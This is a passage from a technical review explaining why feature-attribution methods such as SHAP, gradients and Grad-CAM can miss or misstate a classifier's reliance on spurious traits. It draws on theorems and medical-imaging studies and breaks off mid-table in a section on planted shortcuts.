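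The calculation is correct, but the score compares the output with an average, whereas reliance concerns how the output changes when x changes. At x = 0.5, the score is −0.08, even though raising x raises the output. At x = −0.9, the score is +0.48, even though raising x lowers the output. If someone draws x at random from the baseline and guesses the direction of the slope from the sign of the score, they will be right exactly half the time, because x and −x have the same score and opposite slopes.

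The gradient and occlusion both gave the hospital's tag a misleading zero. SHAP and Integrated Gradients avoided this because they compare the patient with a baseline. But that comparison can also produce misleading zeros, as it does for the x² model.

### Reading an attribution as a test

Bilodeau and colleagues used hypothesis testing to study how much anyone can infer about a model from its attributions. An auditor looks at the attributions for one input and has to choose between two hypotheses about the model. For a possibly spurious feature, the hypotheses are that changing the feature within some range around the input has no effect on the output, or that it changes the output.

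A test is any rule that uses attributions to decide whether a model relies on a feature, such as "report reliance if the score is above 0.1 or below −0.1". Its sensitivity is the probability that it reports reliance when the model relies on the feature, and its specificity is the probability that it reports no reliance when the model does not. Bilodeau and colleagues want guarantees, so they use the lowest value of each probability across models.

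Somebody who ignores the attributions and reports reliance with probability q, by tossing a weighted coin, has a sensitivity of q and a specificity of 1 − q. The two always add up to 1. The main theorem is that no test based on a complete and linear attribution method can be guaranteed to do better:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

The theorem therefore covers SHAP and Integrated Gradients, however cleverly the auditor reads the scores.

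The miss rate m is 1 minus the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate a is 1 minus the specificity, so m + a is at least 1 by the theorem. When m + a equals 1, a clean explanation leaves the probability of reliance unchanged. However, the theorem concerns the worst models, and the average rates over the models an auditor is likely to meet may be lower.

The theorem assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behavior near the input does not determine its behavior elsewhere. Neural networks easily satisfy this assumption. The theorem also assumes that the baseline extends beyond the neighborhood the auditor is asking about.

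### Two models with the same score

The proof constructs models that behave differently near the input but receive the same attribution. In a small version with one feature, the baseline is still the numbers between −1 and 1, the input is 0.5, and the auditor wants to know how the model behaves between 0.4 and 0.6. That interval holds 10% of the baseline.

Inside the interval, model A always outputs 0.5, so it ignores small changes in x. Model B outputs x itself, so its output rises with the input. Both output 0.5 at the input, and both average 0.5 over the interval. Outside it, let both models output some constant c. The score for either model is then

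0.5 − (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × c) = 0.45 − 0.9c

With c = 0.5 the score is 0, with c = 0 it is 0.45, and with c = 1 it is −0.45. Whatever score the auditor sees, it fits A and B equally well. A model that outputs 1 − x inside the interval would have the same score too, although its output falls as x rises. (The jumps at the edges of the interval are not essential. Short ramps can replace them.)

Linearity extends the construction to models that add up a separate function of each feature. Each feature's score is then its function's value at the input minus that function's average over the baseline. Someone can therefore choose any behavior for the function near the input and still get the desired score by adjusting the function far away. For Integrated Gradients with a single baseline point, adjusting the function at that point is enough.

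Bilodeau and colleagues show, as a corollary about spurious features, that attributions from a complete and linear method cannot be guaranteed to beat guessing at whether a model is sensitive to a particular feature. The errors go in both directions. With c = 0.5, the attribution misses model B's sensitivity, since the score is 0 even though the output follows x. With c = 0, the attribution for model A is a false alarm for anyone asking about small changes, since the score is 0.45 even though the output is flat from 0.4 to 0.6.

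Whether that is a false alarm depends on the question, because model A does respond to x when x moves far enough. For a metal tag on an X-ray, the relevant change is usually a large one, removing the tag altogether. A baseline that avoids the problem is the same X-ray with the tag digitally removed, so that only the tag's pixels differ between input and baseline. By completeness, those pixels' scores add up to the output with the tag minus the output without it, so a total of 0 does mean that removing the tag makes no difference to the model's output on this X-ray. But the auditor had to suspect the tag and make the second image, and could have got the same answer without an attribution method by running the model on both images.

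### The gradient and the size of the change

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient accurately describes local behavior if the changes are small enough, which follows from the definition of a gradient. In the x² model at x = 0.577, the gradient predicts that lowering x by 0.1 will lower the output by 0.115, and the actual drop is 0.105.

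How small a change must be for the gradient to estimate its effect well depends on the model. According to the gradient, lowering x by 1 should cut the output by 1.15, but the actual drop is 0.15. Lowering x by 1.15 leaves the output unchanged.

If the slope cannot change faster than some rate β, the gradient's prediction for a change of size δ is off by at most βδ²/2. When the gradient is 0, the output can therefore change by at most βδ²/2. In the x² model β is 2, so the error for a change of 0.1 is at most 0.01. Removing a fully visible tag makes δ equal to 1, and with the same β the bound allows the output to change by 1. This is the full range of a classifier whose output lies between 0 and 1, so the bound cannot rule out an effect of any size.

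### Random models and trained networks

A reader might reasonably object that models A and B are contrived, because no one would train a classifier that behaves one way between 0.4 and 0.6 and another way everywhere else. A method that fails on such models might still work well on ordinary ones.

Bilodeau and colleagues respond partly by considering a random model instead of the worst one. They show that the attribution has the wrong sign with probability at least 1/4, though only when the input is x = 1 and the average of Xⁿ over the baseline lies between 1/2 and 1. Guessing the sign would be wrong half the time, so attributions could still be useful on average. But under these conditions, an auditor who relied on them would get the sign wrong at least a quarter of the time.

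They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and used 20 examples to compare what the attributions suggested with what the networks did. On the image datasets, every method they tested came close to random guessing.

The experiments answer part of the objection, because no one designed those networks to defeat an attribution method, and the attributions still gave little information about their behavior, at least on images. The experiments do not show that attributions are useless for every question about an image classifier. Both the theorem and the experiments concern whether a score reveals how the output responds when an input feature changes. An auditor who sees a highlighted logo may need only a hint to follow up. Ruling out reliance does require knowing how the output responds, because a low score has to mean that the output would stay the same if the feature changed.

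### What an auditor would have to know about the model

If the problem is that the model class is too rich, restricting the class should help. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, worked out which restrictions are enough. They represent what the auditor already knows as a set of functions that the model might be. Seeing the model's prediction for one input removes the functions that would have predicted something else, and seeing the explanation removes those that would have had a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that was still possible after seeing the prediction.

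This is a low bar, and common methods fail to clear it for many familiar classes of models.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even one with a limit on its slope | a function with limits on its slope and on how fast the slope changes |
| Gradient | any polynomial | a polynomial of limited degree with limited coefficients |
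| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |

The limit on the slope alone is not enough because of what Günther and colleagues call wiggles. If a straight line is given ripples too small to affect any prediction noticeably, its overall direction stays the same, but the gradient at a point can take almost any value, depending on where the point sits on a ripple. Limiting how fast the slope can change rules out such ripples. Many image classifiers do not meet this condition. In a ReLU network, the slope jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so its rate of change has no limit.

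A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of tests, such as whether x₁ is above 3, and gives the same output to all inputs that reach the same end point, or leaf. With numerical features, the SHAP scores for an input depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the explained input. A deep enough tree can fit any finite set of other inputs using leaves small enough to exclude every input that shares a value. The scores therefore don't constrain the tree's output for any patient in a dataset who shares no exact value with the patient being explained.

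The result also holds for models that should suit SHAP perfectly, sums of separate trees that each use one feature. SHAP recovers exactly how much each feature's tree contributes at the input, relative to its average. As with x², the auditor still learns only the contribution at that point, and the function could have any shape elsewhere.

A tree with a maximum depth of K has at most 2ᴷ leaves, so it cannot fit arbitrary patterns, and knowing its SHAP scores narrows the set of functions it could compute. But the proof uses samples larger than the number of leaves. For a depth of 20, that is more than a million inputs, so an explanation can be informative in this technical sense and still give an auditor almost no useful information. Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be useful.

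Some explanations are more informative because they describe the model's behavior over a whole region rather than at a single point. Günther and colleagues show that even for decision trees of unlimited depth, a rule that guarantees the same label for every input satisfying it is informative. The nearest input with a different label is also informative, since every closer input must share the original label. In practice, software searches for a nearby input with a different label but cannot guarantee that none is closer. Without that guarantee, the explanation is again uninformative for rich classes of models.

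For the unrestricted classes, Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of explanations remains uninformative to an auditor, because a sufficiently flexible function can be made to fit each one by changing it only in a tiny region. But they count a pattern as ruled out only if it is impossible. They leave open whether many explanations could make a pattern improbable, which would often be enough for an auditor. Their proofs cover only tabular data, not images or text.

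### A score of zero for every patient

In the x² model, x has a score of 0 only at 0.577 and −0.577. An auditor who explained a few more inputs would see that x matters. People often do this systematically by averaging the absolute SHAP scores of each feature over a whole dataset and discarding the features whose average is close to 0.

*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a model can depend on a feature even when that feature's SHAP score is 0 at every data point. Its example is a function of two features on data that forms a ring. The function's output varies with the first feature, but that feature's SHAP score is 0 everywhere on the ring.

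For a simpler case, suppose that half the hospital's patients are sick, every sick patient wears a tag, and no healthy patient does. The model classifies a patient as sick if its output is above 0.5. The scores below come from the version of SHAP that fills in unknown features independently.

| Patient | Occurs in the data | Model's output | SHAP score of the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disease, no tag | yes | 0.4 | 0 |
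| Disease and tag | yes | 0.6 | 0 |
| Tag only | no | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| Disease only | no | 0.9 | 0.15 |

The model classifies every patient in the data correctly, and the tag's SHAP score is 0 for all of them. SHAP attributes the output entirely to the disease, so the explanation looks ideal. Yet if a healthy patient puts on a tag, the output rises from 0.4 to 0.7 and the model classifies the patient as sick. The tag's score is 0 because the tag raises the output by 0.3 for healthy patients and lowers it by 0.3 for sick patients, and SHAP averages the two effects.

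A trained model would probably not cancel so exactly. But the training data contains no one with only a tag or only the disease, so the training loss does not determine what the model outputs for such people. SHAP still uses those outputs to compute its scores for the real patients. Günther and colleagues prove more generally that when two features always have the same value, SHAP is uninformative for a class of functions that are constant within each cell of a grid. It is informative for a similar class when the data covers the whole grid.

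*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that even exact Shapley values can be zero for a feature that is relevant to a prediction and nonzero for one that is irrelevant. An irrelevant feature can also receive a larger score than a relevant one. In addition, people can deliberately build models whose attributions look harmless.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a condition under which a zero can be trusted. They extend the data to every combination of the values that the features take individually, whether or not any real case has that combination. For the hospital, this adds the last two rows of the table, where the tag's score of 0.15 shows that the model uses it. They prove that a feature has a SHAP score of 0 throughout this extended data if and only if the model's output does not depend on it anywhere in that data. The proof does not assume that the model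 is simple.

In practice, the auditor makes the extended data by shuffling each column of the dataset separately, then computes SHAP scores on the shuffled rows. Since scores are rarely exactly 0, Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove an approximate version. Suppose that the model has d features and an output between 0 and 1, and that a feature's average absolute score on the extended data is at most ε. Then some function g that ignores the feature satisfies

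average of (f − g)² < d²·ε

With ten columns and an average score of 0.001, the bound is 0.1, which allows a typical difference of about 0.3 between the model and one that ignores the feature. Reducing that difference to 0.1 requires an average score of no more than 0.0001, which is demanding but achievable for a small table. When the auditor computes the scores from a finite sample, the bound also gains an error term that depends on the model.

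The guarantee is almost useless for images. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features, so d² is about 2.5 billion. To guarantee a typical difference of 0.1, a pixel's average score would have to be below four trillionths. Shuffling also takes every pixel from a different picture, so shuffled X-rays look like static. The approximate bound averages over these shuffled images, almost none of which are real X-rays, so the model could depend heavily on a low-scoring pixel in every real X-ray without violating the bound.

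### When a trait moves together with a valid feature

Correlated features cause another problem, even when an attribution method describes each model correctly. Suppose again that disease and tag always occur together, and that a model adds them up with weights w₁ and w₂:

f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

A model that weights the disease 0.9 and the tag 0.1 gives the same output for every patient in the data as a model with those weights swapped, so training based only on errors doesn't favor either one. If half the patients are sick, SHAP correctly attributes 0.45 to the disease and 0.05 to the tag in the first model for a patient with both, and the reverse in the second. For a healthy patient with a tag, the first model outputs 0.1 and the second outputs 0.9.

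Researchers call this the Rashomon effect. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) defines a precise version of it for explanations. A class of models has the Rashomon property if, for any two features in a correlated group, the first is more important in one model in the class and the second is more important in another. Importance here is a score for the whole model, such as the average absolute SHAP score over a dataset.

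They then consider three things people expect of an importance ranking. It should be faithful, meaning that it orders features as the model's own scores do; stable, meaning that retraining does not change it; and complete, meaning that it ranks one feature above the other in every pair. Completeness here has nothing to do with attributions adding up. They prove that no ranking can be all three if the models have the Rashomon property.

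The proof is short. Take two correlated features and two models that score them in opposite orders. A complete ranking must place one of the features above the other. A stable ranking must keep that order for both models. But then it contradicts the scores of one of them, so it is not faithful. Caraker and colleagues checked the argument with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. (They describe the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is a mistake, since SHAP has both.)

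How often retraining reverses the order of two features depends on how similar they are. If they are interchangeable and training has no built-in preference between them, each ranks higher half the time. Caraker and colleagues found a reversal rate of 48% on a dataset of breast cancer measurements, and unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. If one feature is usually more important, the order reverses less often. When the average gap in importance equals one standard deviation of the variation between training runs, about 16% of models reverse the usual order, and at two standard deviations about 2% do. In the hospital where the tag predicted sickness better than the visible signs of disease did, most models would probably rank the tag first, but an occasional one might not.

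The type of model also matters. Gradient boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it, so a feature picked early leaves less for a correlated feature to explain. For two features with a correlation of ρ, a simplified analysis puts the ratio of their importances at 1/(1 − ρ²), or 5.3 for a correlation of 0.9. Caraker and colleagues measured ratios of 1.3 to 2.5 at that correlation, depending on tree depth, so the formula is a rough guide at best.

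Lasso, a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the weights, is the extreme case. In their analysis, it keeps one feature from a correlated group and sets the weights of the others to exactly 0. If it keeps the disease, the tag's attribution is 0 and the model does ignore the tag. But a slightly different training run could keep the tag and drop the disease with almost the same accuracy, so the auditor's finding about the first model would be false for the second.

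This instability matters less for an audit of one finished model, because the explanation only needs to be faithful to that model. It becomes a problem when someone treats the finding as a property of the data or the training procedure and applies it to the next version. Hospitals and companies retrain their models regularly, and a change of random seed may be enough to shift a model's reliance from a valid feature to a spurious trait that accompanies it. Ordinary test accuracy would barely change as long as the two kept occurring together. Caraker and colleagues draw the same conclusion for fairness audits that use SHAP to look for proxy discrimination, where a model uses a permitted feature as a stand-in for a protected one. If the two features are interchangeable in the data, the audit is equally likely to reach either verdict, depending on the training seed.

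Their remedy is to train many models and average the importances. On artificial data with correlations from 0.5 to 0.9, retraining a single model reversed the order of 16–19% of feature pairs within a correlated group, and averaging over 25 models reduced this to 3–4%. But the least stable pair in the breast cancer data still reversed 30% of the time with 25 models and became stable only with 50.

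When SHAP scores are averaged over enough models, two interchangeable features end up tied. The tie accurately describes the training procedure, which doesn't favor either the disease or the tag. But the hospital will use one model, and the tied averages don't show how much that model relies on the tag. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting its own SHAP scores next to the average, with a warning that the scores might change if the model is retrained.

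## What happens when the trait is not located in any particular pixel or word?

The hospital's tag is easy to discuss because it is a single feature with its own score in the models above. Brightness, sharpness and scanner type have no such feature because they change nearly every pixel a little. An attribution method can therefore show their influence only as a pattern of scores across the image.

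Consider a classifier that uses nothing but the average brightness of an image of 224 by 224 pixels. If brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, the output is

f(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₅₀₁₇₆) / 50,176

Every pixel has the same weight, 1/50,176 or about 0.002%, so a gradient map is a uniform gray. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives each pixel its own brightness divided by 50,176. Software usually stretches the scores to fill the color range before drawing them, so the map looks like the photograph. On an X-ray, where bone is the brightest tissue, the map highlights the bones.

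Each of these scores is correct, and together they add up to the output. The model is also linear, so the gradient predicts the effect of any change exactly. But a radiologist who sees highlighted bones will probably think the model examines bones. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that explanations of brain scans may look right for the wrong reason, because lesions often stand out from the tissue around them.

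Removing parts of the image does not expose the rule either. Blackening a white pixel lowers the output by 0.00002, and blackening a patch of 32 by 32 pixels lowers it by at most 0.02. Brightening the whole image by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1. An auditor could have predicted this from the gradient, using

change in output = Σᵢ gradientᵢ · dᵢ

where dᵢ is the change in pixel i. So the gradient map does contain the answer, but the auditor has to suspect brightness before doing the sum.

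The same problem can occur with text. Suppose a model scores film reviews only by their length. In a review of 200 words, each word accounts for 0.5% of the length, so the highlighting is equally faint from beginning to end.

An attribution map has one number per location, so it can show where the output depends on the image, but not which property of the pixels there the model computed. The table lists four situations in which this limitation matters.

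| Situation | Example | What the map is likely to mark |
|---|---|---|
| The trait is diffuse, meaning that it covers much or all of the image | Overall brightness, or blur, which researchers have also planted as a shortcut | Everything a little, or whatever is bright |
| The model reads the trait from the correct region | The size of the optic disc in an eye photograph | The optic disc |
| The absence of something signals the label | A missing hospital tag | Nothing, or empty background |
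| The trait is absent from the image the auditor inspects | A colored patch that appears only in training images | The animal in the picture |

### A trait with no location

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists generally believe is almost impossible. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays and 0.81 for mammograms. Since race was the label, the networks must have relied on some sign of it, and the researchers wanted to know what that sign was.

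They ruled out the obvious explanations. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 0.65. The average brightness of different tissues gave 0.50, which is chance, so the networks were not using a rule as simple as the one above.

Attribution did not help. The team made Grad-CAM maps, covered the highlighted area of each chest X-ray with a rectangle and ran the network again. The AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, gives values above 0.86 for this test. Even the larger drop is hard to interpret, because a network trained on complete X-rays may do badly on any image with a rectangle covered.

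Retraining the network avoids that difficulty. Banerjee and colleagues divided each chest X-ray into a grid of nine patches. When they blacked out one patch and trained a new network on the rest, the AUC was 0.90 or 0.91, whichever patch was missing. When they trained on a single patch, it was 0.87 or 0.88 for each patch in the top row and between 0.60 and 0.75 in the bottom row. When patches duplicate this much information, removing one region at a time may make every region seem unimportant, just as occlusion gave both the disease and the tag a score of 0.

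The signal was also present in both coarse and fine detail. A low-pass filter keeps the broad patterns of light and dark in an image and removes fine detail, while a high-pass filter does the opposite. Networks trained on low-pass images did well until the images were badly degraded. Networks trained on high-pass images did well even when the radiologists on the team could not tell that the images were X-rays.

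These experiments show that signs of race are available almost everywhere in the image, but not that any one network uses all of them, because the researchers trained a new network for each filter and each patch. The results were different in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of heart ultrasound videos. Networks predicted age and sex well, but they predicted race less accurately and did not generalize well across institutions. The predictions of race seemed to depend on known confounders, so a trait that looks diffuse may sometimes be a collection of traits that an auditor could name.

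### Does a disease detector use race if it encodes race?

If a map cannot show whether a disease detector relies on race, one alternative is to examine the network's internal features. Banerjee and colleagues kept the features of a trained disease detector fixed and replaced its final layer with a new one trained to predict race. The new layer predicted race with an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. They concluded that disease detectors are likely to learn cues related to race and use them in their decisions.

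In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) showed that the second part of this conclusion does not follow. They applied the same test to four networks, using CheXpert chest X-rays.

| Training of the network before the new final layer | AUC, White patients | AUC, Asian patients | AUC, Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
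| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detection, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| None (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on everyday photographs had never processed an X-ray, so it cannot have learned to use race to detect disease. It still did as well on the test as the disease detectors, and even a network with random weights preserved some of the signal. The test therefore shows that a network encodes race, but not that it relies on race to detect disease.

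A network's features can encode race even when its disease output does not depend on race. Suppose a network computes two independent features, x₁ and x₂, with the same normal distribution. The disease output depends only on x₁ + x₂, and race corresponds to the sign of x₁ − x₂. A new final layer could predict race perfectly from these features, but the sum and the difference are independent, so the disease output contains no information about race. Glocker and colleagues point out that the retraining test cannot distinguish this case from one in which disease and race share a direction in the features, which would be a reason to worry.

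Glocker and colleagues then looked for such an overlap. Patients formed no obvious groups by race or sex along the main directions of variation in the disease detector's features, though statistical tests found some associations. The detector initially labeled sick Black patients "no finding" more often than others, with a false-positive rate of 23% against a target of 20%. Once they balanced the test set for race, age and disease prevalence, the rate was 20%. But the detector still missed more cases of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in Black patients, detecting 72% of them, compared with 78% in White patients and 80% in Asian patients. They found no strong evidence that the detector used race, but caution that their methods could miss weak links.

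### The right region for the wrong reason

A diffuse trait at least tends to produce a map that is hard to interpret, whereas a spurious trait located in the correct region can produce one that looks perfect.

Doctors look for glaucoma in the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. At the disc's center is a hollow called the cup. A cup that is large relative to the disc is a sign of glaucoma, but the size of the disc alone is not. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect glaucoma using a dataset of 1,345 eye photographs from three kinds of camera. They blacked out different parts of the photographs, then trained and tested a separate set of networks on each version.

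| Visible part of the photograph | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except a rectangle around the disc | 0.44 |

These results are reassuring, since the networks performed best with the disc alone and were close to chance without it. SHAP also highlighted the disc, along with the edge of the eye, where the three cameras leave different traces.

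To test whether size mattered, the researchers then slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc, but only in photographs of eyes with glaucoma. The AUC of the networks trained on discs alone rose to 1.00 at the smallest enlargement, although a network that compares the cup with the disc should hardly react to this change. Enlarging the blacked-out area in eyes with glaucoma also raised the AUC of the networks trained without the disc, up to a point.

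A map that marks the disc is equally consistent with a network that compares the cup with the disc and one that only measures the disc's size. However, the experiment changed the size of the opening in the mask rather than the disc itself, and a black surround makes an opening easy to measure. It therefore shows that networks trained on cut-out discs respond to the size of the cut-out, but it doesn't show how much a network trained on whole photographs depends on disc size.

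In the same study, Sourget and colleagues examined five conditions using 93,203 chest X-rays and found strong signals outside the lungs. Networks trained and tested on images with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out had an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition. Predicting pneumonia from the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam gave an AUC of only 0.60. Networks trained on whole images did better when tested on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs.

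Some of this could be legitimate. For example, cutting out the lungs along their outline leaves the heart visible, and fluid around the lungs may lie partly outside the cut. But when a radiology resident with five years of experience looked at images with the lungs removed, they found only 2 of the 35 conditions present.

SHAP partly succeeded here. It marked pacemakers in X-rays that a network classified as showing an enlarged heart, a shortcut any doctor can recognize. In images without lungs, however, it marked areas near the edge that contained nothing to explain their importance. Sourget and colleagues add that SHAP explains one image at a time and may miss shortcuts that affect a whole dataset, such as the noise of a particular scanner.

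### Missing tags and sheep without patches

A model can also base its answer on the absence of something from the image. Suppose a hospital's model labels a patient healthy whenever it detects no metal tag, so its "healthy" output is 1 − x₂. For a patient without a tag, Integrated Gradients with a tag-free baseline returns 0 for every pixel, because the model's output is 1 for both the input and the baseline. The map is blank even though the model based its answer on the missing tag.

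SHAP does better if the baseline is a set of patients, half of whom wear tags. The average output is then 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to distribute. If the tag is always in the same corner, that corner gets all 0.5 and the map highlights an empty patch of background. If tags appear equally often in 100 places, and SHAP fills in the hidden areas from one patient at a time, each place gets 0.005. An auditor would have to guess that these faint marks show where a tag could have been.

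Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, tested a related case with a planted shortcut. They added a red square to the bottom right corner of the training images with sheep, then trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows. The network learned to use the square to recognize sheep, so it often mistook sheep for cows in the test images, which had no squares. Their Grad-CAM map for one of these mistakes mainly highlighted the sheep.

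The map could not have highlighted the square, because the photograph did not contain one. The network's reliance on the square would be visible only in an image that had one, and an auditor with a clean test set has none. The mistake was a useful warning, but the map suggested that the network had based its prediction on the animal and got it wrong.

Bacha and George therefore applied attribution to the training images. For each training image, they computed the gradient of the loss, the penalty for a wrong answer, with respect to the network's parameters θ, and compared it with the same gradient for the test image:

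S = cos(∇θ loss(training image), ∇θ loss(test image))

A score S near 1 means that training on one image would adjust the network in nearly the same direction as training on the other. Computing how S changes with each pixel of the training image gives a map of that image. The most influential training images for the misclassified sheep were sheep with red squares, and the maps marked the squares.

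They also checked the method on small photographs of everyday objects. After one training step on an image reduced to the highest-scoring 20% of its pixels, the loss on the related test image fell by 0.08 on average. When they kept a random 20% of the pixels instead, the loss rose by 0.08. The method needs access to the training data, which outside auditors often lack. Its output is still a map of pixels, so if the sheep photographs had differed from the others in overall brightness rather than by a red square, the maps would have been as hard to interpret as those of the brightness classifier.

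### Counting how much attribution falls on the object

Auditors who have many maps to check often reduce each one to a single number, the share of the positive attribution that falls on the object:

object share = (sum of positive scores on the object) / (sum of all positive scores)

They take a high share as a sign of a sound classifier and a low share as a sign that it relies on the background. People who judge maps by eye often apply a similar standard. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that a user may call a map bad when it correctly highlights a shortcut, because the user expected a different map.

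The object share can be badly misleading, as the brightness classifier shows. Suppose a white bird with a brightness of 0.9 fills 40% of a photograph, against dark water with a brightness of 0.1. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives an object share of 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or 86%. For a dark bird of the same size against a bright sky, with the brightness values swapped, the share is 7%. The classifier applies the same rule both times and never identifies the bird. A high share also doesn't rule out reliance on a trait of the object itself, since a glaucoma network that only measured the size of the disc could get a share of 100%.

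In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) tested the check on computer-generated images of 82 kinds of German traffic sign. Some datasets showed each sign in its usual surroundings, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside or a warning about children in a town, while others used random surroundings. The team trained three networks on each dataset and computed object shares with Kernel SHAP and Grad-CAM.

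The check worked in that networks trained with informative backgrounds usually had lower object shares. With Kernel SHAP, their shares were lower by 0.005 to 0.026 in eight of nine comparisons and higher in the ninth. But other factors had larger effects. The table gives the average Kernel SHAP shares for signs photographed from the front.

| Network | Random backgrounds in training | Informative backgrounds in training |
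|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 0.659 | 0.633 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.637 | 0.619 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.742 | 0.731 |

An auditor who required a share of 0.7 would approve the ResNet-50 trained with informative backgrounds and reject both ConvNeXt networks trained with random ones. The share also varied with the shape of the sign. For the ConvNeXt-Small network trained with random backgrounds, it averaged 0.74 for rectangular signs and 0.62 for triangular ones. When Sielemann and colleagues trained networks on signs of only one shape, the share rose by 0.03 to 0.08. They suggest that a network that has to distinguish shapes needs to compare the sign with its background, which is a legitimate reason to use background pixels.

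The informative backgrounds gave the networks only a weak shortcut. The ConvNeXt-Small network trained with them classified 99.88% of signs correctly in their usual surroundings and 99.80% in random ones. The study therefore provides little evidence of how far the object share would fall if a network depended heavily on the background. Sielemann and colleagues conclude that attention to the background is not a fault in itself and that auditors should investigate the reason for it.

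*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) added noise to the object or the background in photographs of everyday objects, measured the effect, and compared the results with Grad-CAM maps. The models differed widely in how sensitive they were to noise on the object, but their maps overlapped with the object to a similar extent. Collecting many maps does not solve this problem. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks image regions by attribution across a whole dataset, which allows statistical tests, but it still identifies only locations.

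Researchers can also measure reliance on the background without a map. *Noise or Signal* (2020) compares a classifier's accuracy when objects appear on backgrounds from their own class with its accuracy when the backgrounds come from random classes. A large drop shows that the classifier relies on the background. But a glaucoma network that relied on the size of the disc could pass a similar test, because moving the disc to another eye's background would not change its size.

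## Do attribution maps expose shortcuts that researchers have planted in image classifiers?

Researchers need networks with known shortcuts to measure how often attribution maps miss them. When the map for an ordinary X-ray network shows no shortcut, the network may not have one, or the map may have missed it. Researchers therefore plant shortcuts by adding an artifact to the training images of one class. They then train a network and check whether its maps mark the artifact.

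In an early example, Ribeiro and colleagues planted snow as a shortcut in a husky and wolf classifier by selecting photographs rather than editing them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a network trained on photographs of faces with a watermark in the bottom right corner. The watermark's boldness depended on whether the person was smiling, and the maps clearly show that the network used it. For one person who is not smiling, the mouth counts toward "not smiling", as it should, but a bold watermark counts against that label.

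These examples show that maps can reveal a shortcut to someone who knows where to look, but not how often maps fail to do so or how often they mark an artifact that the network doesn't use. Planting an artifact does not guarantee that a network will use it. A network trained on tagged X-rays might learn the signs of disease instead, and a map that left out the tag would then be correct.

### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

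In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. To find out whether explanations would reveal this reliance to her, they used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of development, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they gave one class a small tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background.

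After training, they checked whether each network relied on the artifact by computing a spurious score:

spurious score = P(f(x with artifact) = c | f(x) ≠ c)

Here c is the class that had the artifact in training. The score is the share of images not originally classified as c that the network classifies as c once the artifact is added, so it measures reliance directly. The team called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three artifacts. Networks with moderate reliance fall into neither group, probably including the film-review classifier that changed its prediction for 38% of reviews when they contained a contradictory rating.

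The team tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as the calculation passes back through the network. They compared maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures. They treat 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high, and report that unrelated natural images score below 0.005. The table shows the results for tags on hand X-rays. The "ideal map" marks only the tag.

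| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known artifact: spurious network's map of a tagged image, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown artifact: spurious and normal networks' maps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm: spurious and normal networks' maps of a tagged image | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
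| False alarm: normal network's map of a tagged image, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The first row is fairly encouraging. When the tag was in the image, the spurious networks' maps were moderately to highly similar to the ideal map. For the first three methods, the similarity was 0.47–0.51 on knees and 0.71–0.79 on dogs. Stripes gave comparable results.

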